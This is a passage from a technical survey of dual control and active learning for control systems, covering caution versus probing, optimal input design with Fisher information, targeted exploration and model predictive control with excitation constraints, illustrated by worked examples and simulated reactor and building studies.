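| 3. As case 2, more noise | 18.47 | 14.55 | 15.07 | 14.54 |
| 4. As case 2, gain estimate of 0 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| 5. As case 2, c = 1 and more noise | 2.11 | 1.89 | 1.93 | 1.88 |
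| 6. As case 5, a = 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| 7. As case 6, less noise and no charge on the first state | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Caution alone reduced the cost by 5% to 27% in cases 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. An optimal controller could reduce it there by less than another 0.5% by planning for what it would learn. Wonham's judgement thus fits probing in most of these tasks, but not caution. The short horizon helps keep the gain from probing small, because the controller can use its new knowledge only once.

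In case 4, the estimated gain is zero, and both certainty equivalence and open-loop feedback set the first input to zero. The optimal controller lowers the cost by 27%, and the wide-sense controller achieves most of this reduction.

The forecast failed in case 7. Bar-Shalom and Tse say that caution dominated probing in every case except the fourth, and by their formulas the probing part was only about 1% of the total in case 7. But the optimal first input was 0.85, compared with 0.49 for open-loop feedback and 0.08 for the wide-sense controller. The optimal cost was about 4% lower than the cost of open-loop feedback, while the wide-sense controller did worse than certainty equivalence.

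The expansion fails here because it considers only small errors in the gain. Near the estimate of −0.5, the best second input hardly changes with the gain. A weaker actuator needs more input for the same effect, but the penalty on input also makes a smaller effect optimal, and the two influences almost cancel. The expansion therefore assigns very little value to knowing the gain more accurately. With a variance of 0.5, however, there is a 24% probability that the gain is positive, in which case the second input should have the opposite sign.

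A longer horizon does not remove this kind of error. *How active is active learning* (Amman and Tucci, 2018) compares the approximation with a numerical solution of the Bellman equation for a discounted infinite-horizon problem. The comparison uses a stable plant, equal penalties on the state and the input, and four gain estimates from −0.05 to −2. For each estimate, the gain variance is raised from nearly zero to 1.

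The two methods gave almost the same inputs as long as the estimate was at least two standard deviations from zero. With greater uncertainty, the approximation usually gave smaller inputs than the numerical solution. But when the estimate was 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations from zero and the state was far from its target, its inputs were very large. Below 0.1, they pushed the state in the opposite direction from the numerical solution. Near the target, the approximation probed too little. When Amman and Tucci reduced the noise variance from 1 to 0.01, the two methods already gave inputs of opposite sign when the estimate was about 0.4 standard deviations from zero.

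An earlier comparison by the same economists used a plant studied by Beck and Wieland, which was not stable and had no penalty on the input. The two methods produced similar inputs there, with small differences when learning had little effect. Both comparisons measured the size of the inputs and not the resulting losses, so they do not establish how much active learning reduces losses relative to caution. They do show that the approximation is accurate where the gain is well known and probing would help little, and least reliable where the sign of the gain is in doubt.

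A controller can probe optimally and still never learn the true parameters. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied tasks that continue forever, with later rewards counting less. They proved that under general conditions the controller's beliefs converge, though not always to the truth. The optimal strategy leads to complete learning in some of these problems but not in others.

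The plot is therefore most useful for deciding which tasks are worth a proper simulation. If the probing part is large, or if the gain estimate lies within about one standard deviation of zero, the engineer can simulate a cautious and a dual controller on the same random gains and disturbances. The gains should come from the whole initial belief, including values with the opposite sign to the estimate.

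## Designing an identification experiment before control begins

An engineer can separate the two tasks that a dual controller combines by first running a planned experiment to estimate the plant's parameters (system identification) and then designing the controller from the estimates. The engineer chooses the input before the experiment starts, so a cautious controller cannot shrink it and turn-off cannot occur during the experiment. The heuristic test signals described earlier have a fixed pattern and amplitude, whereas optimal experiment design calculates which signal gives the most useful information for a given cost.

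### The Fisher information matrix

Take a linear model y(t) = φ(t)ᵀθ + e(t), where φ(t) lists known numbers such as past inputs, θ holds the unknown coefficients, and the noise e is Gaussian with variance σ². The Fisher information matrix is

M = (1/σ²) × the sum of φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ over the experiment

Its inverse, P, is a lower bound on the covariance of any unbiased estimate. If φ contains only inputs chosen in advance, least squares reaches the bound exactly. With one unknown gain and unit noise, M is the sum of the squared inputs, which is also the amount by which 1/s grows in the running example.

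With several coefficients, one experiment may estimate some combinations better and others worse than another experiment does, so the engineer needs a single number to minimise. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues give the definitions that became standard in the 1970s:

- The D-optimal experiment minimises the determinant of P, and with it the volume of the confidence region.
- The L-optimal experiment minimises the trace of WP, where the matrix W weights the errors. With equal weights, this is the sum of the variances, and the experiment is also called A-optimal.
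- The E-optimal experiment minimises the largest eigenvalue of P, which is the variance in the worst direction.

These targets can lead to very different experiments. Suppose an engineer divides a fixed input power between two actuators, each with one unknown gain and its own sensor, and the second sensor has nine times the noise variance of the first. The determinant is smallest if each actuator gets half the power. The sum of the variances is smallest if the actuator with the noisier sensor gets 75%, and the worst variance is smallest if it gets 90%. Minimizing the determinant has the practical advantage that the best design does not depend on the units of the parameters.

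### Why the input spectrum is the design variable

Consider the model

y(t) = b₁u(t) + b₂u(t−1) + e(t)

with unit noise variance, an input with a mean square of 1, and 100 samples. Let ρ be the average of u(t)u(t−1). Ignoring the ends of the record, M has 100 in both diagonal positions and 100ρ in the other two. Inverting it gives a variance of 0.01/(1 − ρ²) for each coefficient, 0.02/(1 + ρ) for their sum and 0.02/(1 − ρ) for their difference.

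| Input | ρ | Variance of each coefficient | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Slowly varying noise | 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| Constant | 1 | cannot be estimated | 0.010 | cannot be estimated |
| Alternating sign | −1 | cannot be estimated | cannot be estimated | 0.010 |

Only the input's power and ρ matter, not the exact sequence of inputs. For a longer model, more averages of the same kind matter, such as the average of u(t)u(t−2). The input's spectrum, the distribution of its power over frequency, determines all of these averages. For example, a sine wave that advances by an angle ω per sample has ρ = cos ω.

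Working with the spectrum also makes the optimisation convex, so any local optimum is a global one. In a long experiment, each frequency contributes to M a fixed matrix multiplied by the power at that frequency, so M is linear in the powers. The solver maximises the logarithm of the determinant of M, which is a concave function, subject to the linear constraints that no power is negative and the total does not exceed the limit. Optimising the 100 input values directly would not be a convex problem, because an input sequence and its negative are equally informative, but their average is zero input, which gives no information. Once the solver has found the best spectrum, the engineer produces a signal with that spectrum by adding sine waves or filtering white noise.

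Mehra developed this frequency-domain approach in *Optimal Inputs for Linear System Identification* (1974). Goodwin and Payne covered experiment design in their textbook *Dynamic System Identification* (1977), and Zarrop published a monograph on it in 1979. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues write in *Optimal Experiment Design for Open and Closed-loop System Identification* that this early work relied entirely on the covariance of the parameters, while later work considered how the model would be used. In *Input Design*, Gevers and Bombois place an intermediate step in the 1980s, when new formulas gave the variance of the estimated transfer function, which describes the plant's response at each frequency.

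### Designing for what the controller needs

In the example with two coefficients, white noise is best by all three of the usual criteria (with equal weights in the trace), but it is the wrong choice for some controllers. To hold the output at a constant target w, a controller applies u = w/(b₁ + b₂), so it needs only the sum. To first order, an error in the estimated sum increases the expected squared deviation by the error's variance times w²/(b₁ + b₂)². If the sum is 1 and the target is 5, this increase is 0.50 after the white-noise experiment and 0.25 after the constant-input experiment. If the target instead switches between 5 and −5 at every step, the controller needs the difference between the coefficients, which cannot be estimated from the constant-input experiment.

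Hjalmarsson and co-authors developed this idea as application-oriented input design, which Annergren, Larsson and colleagues describe in a 2017 overview. The engineer first defines how much each modelling error would degrade the controller. This gives a set of acceptable models, and the experiment must be informative enough for the confidence region to fit inside that set. The region can remain wide in directions that barely affect control.

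Bombois and co-authors reversed the optimisation. Their least-costly identification fixes the performance that the controller must achieve and looks for the least demanding experiment that makes it possible. For example, keeping the error in b₁ + b₂ below 0.2 with 95% probability takes 97 samples with a constant input of unit power and 193 with white noise of the same power.

The answer also depends on what the engineer wants to minimize. If b₁ = b₂ = 0.5, the constant input moves the output by 1 at every step, while white noise adds only 0.5 to the output's mean square. The accumulated squared disturbance is about 97 in each experiment. The constant input saves time and input energy here but does not reduce the total disturbance to production.

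A very specialised experiment leaves little useful data if the task changes. An input with ρ = 0.9 is a good compromise because it raises the variance of the estimated sum only from 0.0100 to 0.0105, and each coefficient can still be estimated with a variance of 0.053.

### Targeted exploration followed by robust control

A robust controller must work for every plant in a confidence region, not only the estimated one. Several recent methods, known as targeted exploration, design the experiment together with such a controller so that exploration reduces the uncertainty that limits control.

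Umenberger and Schön (2019), in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, start from a result by Mania and colleagues. Certainty equivalence is nearly optimal in the long run for linear plants with quadratic cost, provided the estimates are already good enough for the controller to stabilise the true plant. Umenberger and Schön therefore minimise the cost for the estimated plant but require stability for the whole confidence region:

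1. Estimate the plant and its confidence region from preliminary data.
2. Divide the task into a learning period and a period that uses the results.
3. Predict how much information a candidate first controller would collect in the learning period.
4. Choose the first and second controllers together to minimise the total cost. The first must stabilise every plant in the present region, and the second every plant in the smaller region predicted for later.
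5. Run the first controller, then redesign the second with the data actually collected.

The prediction in step 3 assumes, as the Bar-Shalom–Tse algorithm does, that the estimates themselves will not change. The predicted information is quadratic in the first controller's design, so Umenberger and Schön replace it with a linear lower bound. This makes the problem convex except for one number, which the program finds by trying a grid of values.

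Umenberger and Schön tested the method 1,000 times on a plant with two states and two inputs. Its competitors included a controller that did not explore deliberately and a greedy controller that added random noise to its input. The greedy controller did slightly better than the targeted method in the second period, but its exploration added more cost than it saved, and the targeted method had the lowest total cost. Umenberger and Schön say they tuned the noise to give both methods the same exploration cost. But the greedy controller did better in the second period and worse overall, which implies that its exploration cost was higher in practice, so the experiment doesn't compare the two kinds of exploration at exactly equal cost.

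Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential learning and control*, wanted a guarantee before the experiment begins. Their exploration input is a sum of sine waves at frequencies chosen by the engineer. The program optimises the amplitudes and also designs a controller whose gains are a function of the estimates the experiment will produce. The design therefore does not assume that the estimates stay the same, and the engineer does not have to redesign the controller after the experiment.

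The test plant is a chain of four states. The input acts directly only on the last state and reaches the first through the other three, which makes the first state hard to excite. With the same input energy over 100 steps, the targeted input produced about ten times as much information about the first state's influence as white Gaussian noise did.

Most of this advantage comes from using low frequencies. Each link in the chain weakens fast signals, and for this plant a constant input gives the first state a mean square about 8.7 times as large as white noise of the same power does. Low-pass filtered noise would therefore have been a stronger baseline. A purely constant input would still be a poor experiment because it cannot separate all the coefficients.

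The same example shows how far guaranteed performance can fall short of what is possible with a known plant. The performance measure is the long-run root-mean-square size of the state, in units of the noise standard deviation. A controller that knows the plant achieves 2.65, and a robust controller based only on the initial estimates guarantees 3.05. The sequential method could guarantee no lower than about 2.85, however much energy it used for exploration, so it closed only about half the gap. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to their controller design, which uses one stability proof for all plants in the region. The guarantee also relies on formulas for infinitely long experiments, although the example has only 100 steps.

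The later paper *Beyond Asymptotics* (Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and Allgöwer, 2025) removes that assumption. It derives an accuracy guarantee for experiments of finite length, including the initial period before the plant has settled into its response to the sine waves. The bounds are very conservative. The paper's example, a chain of three states, uses between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ time steps. At a thousand steps per second, the shortest experiment would take 116 days. In four of the six trials, the initial estimate was already assumed to be at least as accurate as the target. The example shows how experiment length affects the required energy, but it does not provide a practical design or a comparison with random inputs.

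*Robust targeted exploration for systems with non-stochastic disturbances* (2024) assumes disturbances of limited total energy instead of random noise. Such disturbances can represent nonlinear effects that the linear model leaves out, and the paper tests its method on a plant with such effects.

### The best input depends on the unknown plant

In the model with two coefficients, M depends only on the input, but when φ contains past states, M also depends on the unknown coefficients. Take the plant x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) + e(k) with b = 1. A constant input of 1 eventually moves the state by 10 if a = 0.9, but only by 2 if a = 0.5. The information about a grows with the square of the state, so an engineer who believes that a = 0.9 when it is 0.5 expects 25 times too much information. The best input therefore depends on the parameter the experiment is meant to estimate, and *A case study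 in ensemble optimal control for Bayesian input design* (2025) calls this circularity a central difficulty of experiment design.

A robust design must produce enough information for every plant consistent with the initial knowledge, so in this example the input has to be strong enough for a = 0.5. If a is really 0.9, an input of 0.2 would have moved the state by the required 2, but the robust input of 1 moves it by 10. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect in their 2023 experiments. Their input always produced more information than they had specified, and the excess was greatest when the initial estimates were poor. The design can also take a lot of computation. With their settings, the formula for bounding the uncertain response by random sampling requires about 7,600 sampled plants.

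An average-case design minimises the expected cost over a probability distribution of the parameters. *A case study in ensemble optimal control for Bayesian input design* describes this as more robust than designing for a single guess. However, an experiment that does well on average can still be uninformative for an unlikely plant, which may be the real one.

Sequential design uses several shorter experiments, each planned with the estimates from the one before. It can begin with a small input and increase it if the response is weak. Adaptive design goes further and chooses every input from the data collected so far. *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025) gives an adaptive algorithm for a plant with n states and m inputs. If the inputs can steer every state, the experiment ends after n + m steps. Without further knowledge, no shorter experiment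 can identify the plant, because each state equation has n + m unknown coefficients. This count assumes exact measurements. With noise, an estimate from n + m steps may be very inaccurate.

Pronzato (2008) traces the connections between optimal inputs and the designed perturbations of adaptive control in *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems*. The two differ little when an experiment's input is replanned at every step and must also regulate the plant.

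Safety is another reason to design experiments this way, since a strong input is dangerous when its effect is unknown. Liu and Khosravi (2026) point out in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* that many safe methods require knowledge that may be hard to obtain, such as a safe set of states, a safe input or a stabilising controller. Their method assumes a stable plant and a probability distribution for its coefficients. At every step it replans the coming inputs, trading control cost against information, and keeps the output within its limits with high probability.

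Such a constraint loosens as the uncertainty falls. Suppose the static gain has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the output, apart from noise, must stay between −1 and 1 with 95% probability. The largest permitted constant input is then 0.51. After 100 samples at this level with unit noise, the gain's standard deviation falls to 0.19. If the estimate is 1, the limit rises to 0.76. The first input is small for much the same reason as a cautious one, but here the design gives a separate reason to use the permitted range. Liu and Khosravi also add bounded random perturbations so that they can prove that the uncertainty keeps shrinking.

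### What a separate experiment gives up

A controller that stops updating its estimates when the experiment ends wastes the data from normal operation. Suppose the constant-input experiment estimates b₁ + b₂ with a variance of 0.01, the true sum is 1, and the output must then stay at a target of 1 for 10,000 steps. If the controller keeps its first estimate, the remaining error adds about 100 to the expected sum of squared deviations. If it updates the estimate after every measurement, the error adds only about 4.6. The controller's ordinary input is close to 1, so each step provides about as much information about the sum as a step of the experiment did, without extra probing.

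Drifting parameters increase the loss. With a drift variance of 0.02 per step, as in several earlier examples, the variance of an estimate rises from 0.01 to 0.03 in a single step without new data. Each repeat of the experiment would interrupt production, and a schedule fixed in advance would not adjust for disturbances that happen to excite the plant.

Experiments without feedback can also provide the wrong data. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, found that identification with a controller in operation leads to the best final controller if the model can represent the true plant exactly. For instance, data collected under u = −2x from the earlier plant with unknown a and b can establish the ratio a/b, which is all a controller needs to cancel the old state. A planned experiment can gain the same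 advantage by adding its test signal to the input of an existing controller.

However, *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes that when the cost penalises the input, running a nearly optimal controller does not reveal enough to compute the optimal one. For example, a one-step controller that minimises the squared next state plus the squared input applies u = −0.4x when a = 1 and b = 0.5, and the data show only that a − 0.4b = 0.8. A plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1 would produce the same data under this controller but should have u = −0.6x. Some deliberate excitation is therefore necessary in this case, either before control begins or during it.

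The engineer also has to decide when to end the experiment. Umenberger and Schön's method leaves the length of the learning period to the user. They suggest planning for several periods, or replanning at every step, but this makes the optimisation harder. Collecting data can also be expensive, especially for models that need a lot of it, such as neural networks. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) says that input design for learned models has received little attention. It lists designing informative inputs as an open problem when the model must also have properties that the controller relies on.

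## Building active learning into model predictive control

A separate experiment interrupts production, and its results go out of date. The everyday controller can avoid both problems by producing informative data while it works. In many plants, that controller uses model predictive control (MPC). Heirung, Paulson and colleagues (2018), in *Model Predictive Control with Active Learning under Model Uncertainty*, call MPC the most widely used approach to advanced control of plants with several variables and constraints.

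At every step, an MPC controller uses a model to predict the plant's response to a sequence of future inputs. It finds the sequence with the lowest predicted cost among those that keep the inputs and the state within their limits. It then applies only the first input, measures the result and repeats the calculation. With a linear model, linear limits and a quadratic cost, each calculation is a quadratic program, a convex problem that standard software solves reliably.

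Ordinary MPC treats its model as exact, so caution cannot turn it off, but it can stop generating informative data when it works well. Once the output is steady at a constant target, the controller has little to correct, so its input becomes almost constant. In the earlier model with two coefficients, data from a constant input determine only their sum. The controller can hold the target even when its estimates of both coefficients are wrong, and the error appears only when the target changes. An MPC controller that includes parameter uncertainty in its cost function, but does not predict how new data will reduce that uncertainty, is cautious and can turn off like other cautious controllers.

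*Stochastic model predictive control with active uncertainty learning* (Mesbah, 2018) surveys methods that add probing to MPC. Like earlier dual controllers, these methods are either explicit or implicit, and the explicit ones add a constraint or a cost term. According to Heirung and colleagues, a constraint may force too much probing, and a cost term needs tuning so that the controller probes only when probing helps. Implicit methods generally avoid these difficulties but need more computation.

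### Requiring excitation

Genceli and Nikolaou added an excitation constraint to MPC in 1996. Nikolaou and Eker gave the full formulation in *Adaptive Control through On-line Optimization* (1998). It keeps the usual objective and limits, but also requires recent data to contain a minimum amount of information in every parameter direction. If φ is the vector of inputs that multiply the unknown coefficients, the sum of φφᵀ over a window must have no eigenvalue below a chosen level ρ. An engineer can switch between the learning version and ordinary MPC by adding or removing this constraint, although Nikolaou and Eker describe deciding when to switch as a formidable question.

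*Persistently Exciting Model Predictive Control Using FIR Models* (Marafioti, Bitmead and Hovd, 2010) applies the persistent excitation constraint only to the first planned input, together with inputs the plant has already received. If later planned inputs also counted, the controller could keep postponing a test by planning no input now and a test at the next step, then making the same plan one step later.

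For the running example, take a horizon of two steps, an input limit of 1 and a window of two inputs. At step k, the controller chooses u(k) and u(k+1) to minimise

x̂(k+1)² + x̂(k+2)²

subject to

- x̂(k) = x(k)
- x̂(j+1) = x̂(j) + m u(j), for j = k and k+1
- −1 ≤ u(j) ≤ 1, for j = k and k+1
- u(k)² + u(k−1)² ≥ ρ

Suppose that ρ = 0.5 and the last input was 0.1. The table shows two decisions for a plant whose true gain is 1, with no disturbance during the first step.

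| | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| State x | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Gain estimate m | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Gain variance s | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary MPC input | −0.40 | 0.75 |
| Smallest input size that meets the excitation constraint | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Best negative input and its predicted cost | −0.70 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.32) |
| Best positive input and its predicted cost | 0.70 (0.31) | 0.75 (0.00) |
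| Input applied | −0.70 | 0.75 |

The constraint changes the first input from −0.40 to −0.70. At the second decision, the ordinary input already satisfies the constraint, so the controller leaves it unchanged. The predicted cost ignores uncertainty in the gain, so it understates how much the first test worsens control. When that uncertainty is included, the larger input raises the expected squared next state from 1.16 to 1.51.

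A constraint over a short window can be very disruptive. For the model with two coefficients, a window of two and ρ = 0.5, Marafioti and colleagues' formulas permit only inputs below −0.12 or above 4.12 after two successive inputs of 1. If the actuator's limit is 2, the controller has to reverse the sign of its input, even if an input of 1 was holding the output on target.

With a longer window, ordinary corrections can supply more of the excitation. In the running example with a known gain of 0.5, the earlier input floor of 0.5 acts on about one step in five. If the squares of the last five inputs must instead sum to at least 1.25, which keeps the same mean square, ordinary control breaks the rule on only about 0.3% of steps. Marafioti and colleagues note, however, that for a fixed ρ, a longer window slows the convergence of the estimates.

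They tested their controller in simulation on a plant with three coefficients, input limits of ±2, a ten-step horizon and a six-step window. Over 500 steps, the input contained three distinct frequency peaks, just enough to estimate the three coefficients. They did not compare the control cost with that of ordinary MPC.

### Handling the nonconvex part

In the first decision of the table, the controller may apply anything from −1 to −0.7 or from 0.7 to 1, but nothing between the two ranges. The permitted set is therefore not convex, and a single quadratic program cannot search it. Marafioti and colleagues solve one quadratic program for each range and apply the better result. Two programs are enough because the constraint restricts only one input. If each of ten planned inputs had its own pair of ranges, there would be 1,024 combinations.

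Genceli and Nikolaou kept a matrix constraint and solved a sequence of convex semidefinite programs whose solutions converge to a local optimum. According to Nikolaou and Eker, the computational load is not much higher than that of the quadratic programs in standard MPC.

The scalar case shows how successive convex approximation can work. The input u must satisfy u² ≥ 0.49. For any trial value v, u² is at least 2vu − v², so requiring 2vu − v² ≥ 0.49, which is linear in u, guarantees the original constraint. Starting from v = −0.4, the ordinary MPC input, this gives u ≤ −0.81. Repeating the step from −0.81 gives u ≤ −0.71, and the next repetition gives u ≤ −0.70. Starting from v = +0.4 leads to +0.70, the worse option, and starting from zero leaves no permitted input.

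The limits may also conflict. With ρ = 1.5, the first decision would need an input of about 1.22, more than the actuator can deliver. Nikolaou and Eker therefore include slack variables, which let the controller miss the excitation target or an output limit at a heavy penalty. The optimisation then always has a solution, but the plant may not get the excitation the engineer specified.

Two separate ranges also appear in data-driven predictive control, which predicts from recorded inputs and outputs without first estimating the coefficients. Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden (2025) point out in *Persistently Exciting Data-Driven Model Predictive Control* that such methods usually assume persistent excitation without guaranteeing it. They characterise the inputs that would destroy excitation and exclude them with a pair of disjoint linear constraints.

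### Putting a value on information

An excitation constraint treats all parameter directions alike. Larsson and co-authors instead constrain the Fisher information matrix, following the application-oriented approach described earlier.

*Dual adaptive model predictive control* (2017), by Heirung, Ydstie and Foss, derives the value of information from the control cost. The controller minimises the expected output error, counting both the present parameter errors and those it predicts for later steps. An early test can therefore lower the total expected error by reducing the error later in the plan. The model is a weighted sum of filtered past inputs, so the controller can calculate the future probability distributions for any candidate input sequence. This turns the stochastic problem into a deterministic one, and the controller does not need to sample random outcomes.

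Predicting only the variance can still undervalue learning. In the turn-off example with x = 1, m = 0.1, s = 1 and no input limit, suppose a two-step planner follows the predicted mean path, updates the variance and keeps the gain estimate at 0.1. It applies −0.20, which has an exact expected cost of 4.92 over the two steps. The expected cost is 4.96 for the cautious input and 4.79 for the optimal input, −0.52. The planner misses most of the benefit because it ignores the chance that the next measurement will move the estimate far enough from 0.1 to make a larger correction worthwhile.

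### Branching on what the controller may learn

A scenario tree includes these possible changes. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019), by Arcari and co-authors, divides the horizon into two parts:

1. In the dual part, the plan branches on possible measurements. Each branch has its own updated belief, so the next input can differ from branch to branch.
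2. In the exploitation part, the belief at the end of each branch stays fixed, and the controller plans one sequence of inputs for the remaining steps.

The controller optimises the whole tree and applies the input at its root, which all branches share. In *Dual Stochastic MPC for Systems with Parametric and Structural Uncertainty*, Arcari, Hewing and Schlichting extended the method to plants that may follow any of several models, each with unknown parameters. The dual part has to be short because the tree grows quickly. Three branches at each of four steps give 81 scenarios.

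The number of branches can determine whether the controller probes. With x = 0, m = 0, s = 1 and two steps left, the optimal input is 0.28 or −0.28. But if the tree has two equally likely branches, with the next measurement one standard deviation above or below its prediction, the best input is zero. In both branches, the better estimate exactly offsets the larger deviation that a probe would cause at the second step.

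Adding a middle branch changes this. The middle branch has a probability of 2/3, and the outer branches lie 1.73 standard deviations away with a probability of 1/6 each, which keeps the variance the same. The controller then applies 0.37, with an exact expected cost of 2.98, compared with 2.97 at the optimum and 3.00 for no input. In the turn-off example, the two-branch tree gives −0.05 and the three-branch tree gives −0.60, while the optimum is −0.52. A tree with too few branches can therefore reproduce turn-off even though its planned inputs react to new data.

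### Exploring without breaking the limits

Robust MPC keeps test inputs safe by requiring every plan to respect the limits for all plants and disturbances in a given set.

Suppose the gain in the running example lies between 0.2 and 1, each disturbance lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the state must stay between −1 and 1, and the input limit is 2. At x = 0.5, any input from −1.2 to 0.2 is safe at the next step. A test input of +0.5 could push the state to 1.3. If the true gain is 0.5 and the controller applies −0.8 with no disturbance, the next state is 0.1. This measurement rules out gains above 0.875, so the safe range at the new state is −0.91 to 0.69 instead of −0.8 to 0.6.

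Engineers call this kind of estimation set-membership identification. Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020), in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, combined it with a predicted worst-case cost. Their controller explores the parameter values that most affect performance and guarantees that the state and input stay within their limits. They report advantages over an adaptive MPC controller that learns only passively.

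Such a scheme stays safe only if every step leaves a safe input for the next one, a property called recursive feasibility. The example has this property because even at x = 1, any input between −1.7 and −1.5 keeps the next state within its limits, and learning only shrinks the set of possible gains, so an input that was safe stays safe. The guarantee fails if the real gain drifts out of the set or a disturbance exceeds its bound.

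Hernandez and Trodden (2015), in *Persistently Exciting Tube MPC*, split the input into a regulating part and an exciting part. The regulator treats the exciting part as a bounded disturbance, and an extra nonconvex constraint makes that part informative. The split simplifies the safety argument but can restrict the exciting part to small values. In the example, the regulator can keep the state within its limits only if the total disturbance is at most 1/3. The real disturbance accounts for 0.3 of this, so the exciting part must stay below about 0.033 in size, although much larger inputs are safe at x = 0.5.

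*Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) represents nonlinear plants as linear models whose coefficients vary during operation. An ordinary MPC problem first gives a safe plan surrounded by a tube of permitted states. A second problem then finds the most informative test inputs that keep the predicted state inside the tube. The paper proves that the first problem stays feasible for any test input within a stated bound. The engineer can therefore choose excitation, Fisher information or predicted covariance as the exploration objective without redoing the proof.

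In *Augmenting MPC schemes with active learning*, Soloperto, Köhler and Allgöwer aim to guarantee performance. One way to limit the cost of exploration is to set a budget for the predicted cost. In the first decision of the earlier table, a budget of 0.1 would permit an input of −1, whose predicted cost is 0.09. But the budget limits the cost only under the current estimate, so a guarantee for the real plant also has to cover errors in the estimated gain.

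Stability is harder to combine with learning. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Persistent Excitation Conditions* (2022) divides much of the earlier work into schemes that guarantee stability and constraint satisfaction but leave out excitation, and schemes that force excitation without either guarantee. It places a 2014 method by Marafioti and co-authors in the second group. Hernandez Vicente and Trodden (2019), in *Stabilizing predictive control with persistence of excitation for constrained linear systems*, again split the input and optimise the exciting part separately, to obtain convergent estimates in a deterministic setting. If the input has to keep exciting the plant, the state generally cannot settle exactly on its target, so a stability proof can show only that the state stays in a region around the target.

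### Two simulated reactors

Heirung and colleagues compared four ways of handling a sudden 10% fall in the reaction's rate constant in a simulated chemical reactor. The controller had to hold a concentration at 0.5, with a lower limit of 0.485.

| Controller | Result after the change |
|---|---|
| MPC with a fixed model | Concentration well below the limit |
| MPC switched off for a test lasting 1.5 minutes, then restarted with a new model | Frequent small violations and the lowest productivity |
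| MPC with continuous passive estimation | Slow learning, a large offset and violations |
| MPC with continuous estimation and triggered test steps | Fast learning and no violations |

The open-loop test estimated the rate constant to within 2.4%, but the plant had drifted so far by then that the controller could not bring it back. The test steps were also five times as large as those in the last row. The comparison shows the danger of switching off a controller during a fault, but it is a weak test of planned experiments in general, because an engineer could have added a small test signal while the controller was running.

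The winning controller added fixed-size steps to the flow when the prediction error exceeded a threshold. It did not optimise the value of information. It also reset the estimator's covariance to a large value, which makes the estimates respond faster to new data. Heirung and colleagues describe no such reset for the passive controller, so part of the improvement may come from the reset rather than the test steps. Testing a passive controller with the same reset would separate the two effects.

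Their second study used a bioreactor whose feed concentration fell by 70% after three hours. The controller had three candidate models. After productivity dropped, it began to minimise the control cost plus a weighted bound on the risk of choosing the wrong model. In one run, the controller identified the change in 4.9 hours with probing, compared with 7.6 hours without it. Over 20 runs of 16 hours, average productivity was 3.59 with active learning, 3.16 with passive learning and 2.83 with no learning.

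Part of the 14% advantage over passive learning comes from earlier repair, because the simulation restored the plant half an hour after the controller detected the fault. Active learning is valuable here mainly for diagnosing faults. Heirung and colleagues chose the weight from simulations of the process and report no standard errors for the averages.

### The building-control study

*Approximate dual control maintaining the value of information* (Klenske, Hennig and colleagues, 2016) applied a version of the Bar-Shalom–Tse method to building control. The task was to keep one room within a temperature range at the lowest energy cost, using a heat pump whose heating and cooling efficiency was unknown. The range was narrower during working hours, and electricity was cheaper at night.

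An MPC controller first computed the cheapest plan using the estimated efficiencies. A dual controller then searched for the current input that best balanced following this plan against learning the efficiencies. Penalties replaced the hard temperature limits because a Gaussian belief always leaves some probability of a violation.

Klenske and colleagues simulated 50 combinations of building and weather for one day each, in 144 steps of ten minutes. A controller that knew the true efficiencies had an average cost of 34.5. The next table shows how far the other controllers exceeded that cost.

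| Controller | Average cost | Cost above known efficiencies | Standard error of this difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 49.4 | 15.0 | 3.8 |
| Average of inputs computed for sampled efficiencies | 45.2 | 10.7 | 2.6 |
| Exploration bonus | 44.6 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Dual control | 41.8 | 7.3 | 1.5 |

The dual controller halved the avoidable cost of certainty equivalence, which reduced the total cost by about 16%. Its advantage over the exploration bonus is less certain, because the difference of 2.9 is not much larger than the standard errors. Klenske and colleagues report no case-by-case comparison and say that the variation makes strong general conclusions difficult.

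As in Klenske and Hennig's cart experiments, the controller with the bonus also explored parts of the system that were irrelevant to the task. On a day that needed only heating, it tested the cooling too, while the dual controller learned only about the heating. On days that needed both, the two controllers performed almost equally well.

The building study, the two reactor studies and the 2010 work by Marafioti and colleagues report no computing times, so they don't show how much longer the added optimisation takes. The building controller has ten minutes between decisions, which may be enough for its search, but a faster plant would leave far less time.

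### Comparison with occasional test signals

None of these simulations compares an optimised dual MPC controller with a well-tuned MPC controller that stays on, estimates continuously and adds a small test signal when its predictions get worse. The reactor study suggests that this simpler design can perform well. In the building study, the simplest alternative to dual control would be a short heating test at the night tariff on cold days and a cooling test on hot days. The exploration bonus does not represent this alternative, because it rewards knowledge of both efficiencies whatever the weather.

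An optimised controller should have its clearest advantage where a fixed rule would choose the wrong time or direction. Heirung and colleagues examined this by numerically solving the Bellman equation, with and without planned learning, for two scalar models, one stable with a weak input and the other unstable with a strong input. Planned learning had little value near the target, because ordinary control identified the right model there with little loss of performance. It was most valuable when the state was far from the target and the models were about equally likely. A plant that rarely leaves its set point may gain little from anything more elaborate than triggered tests.

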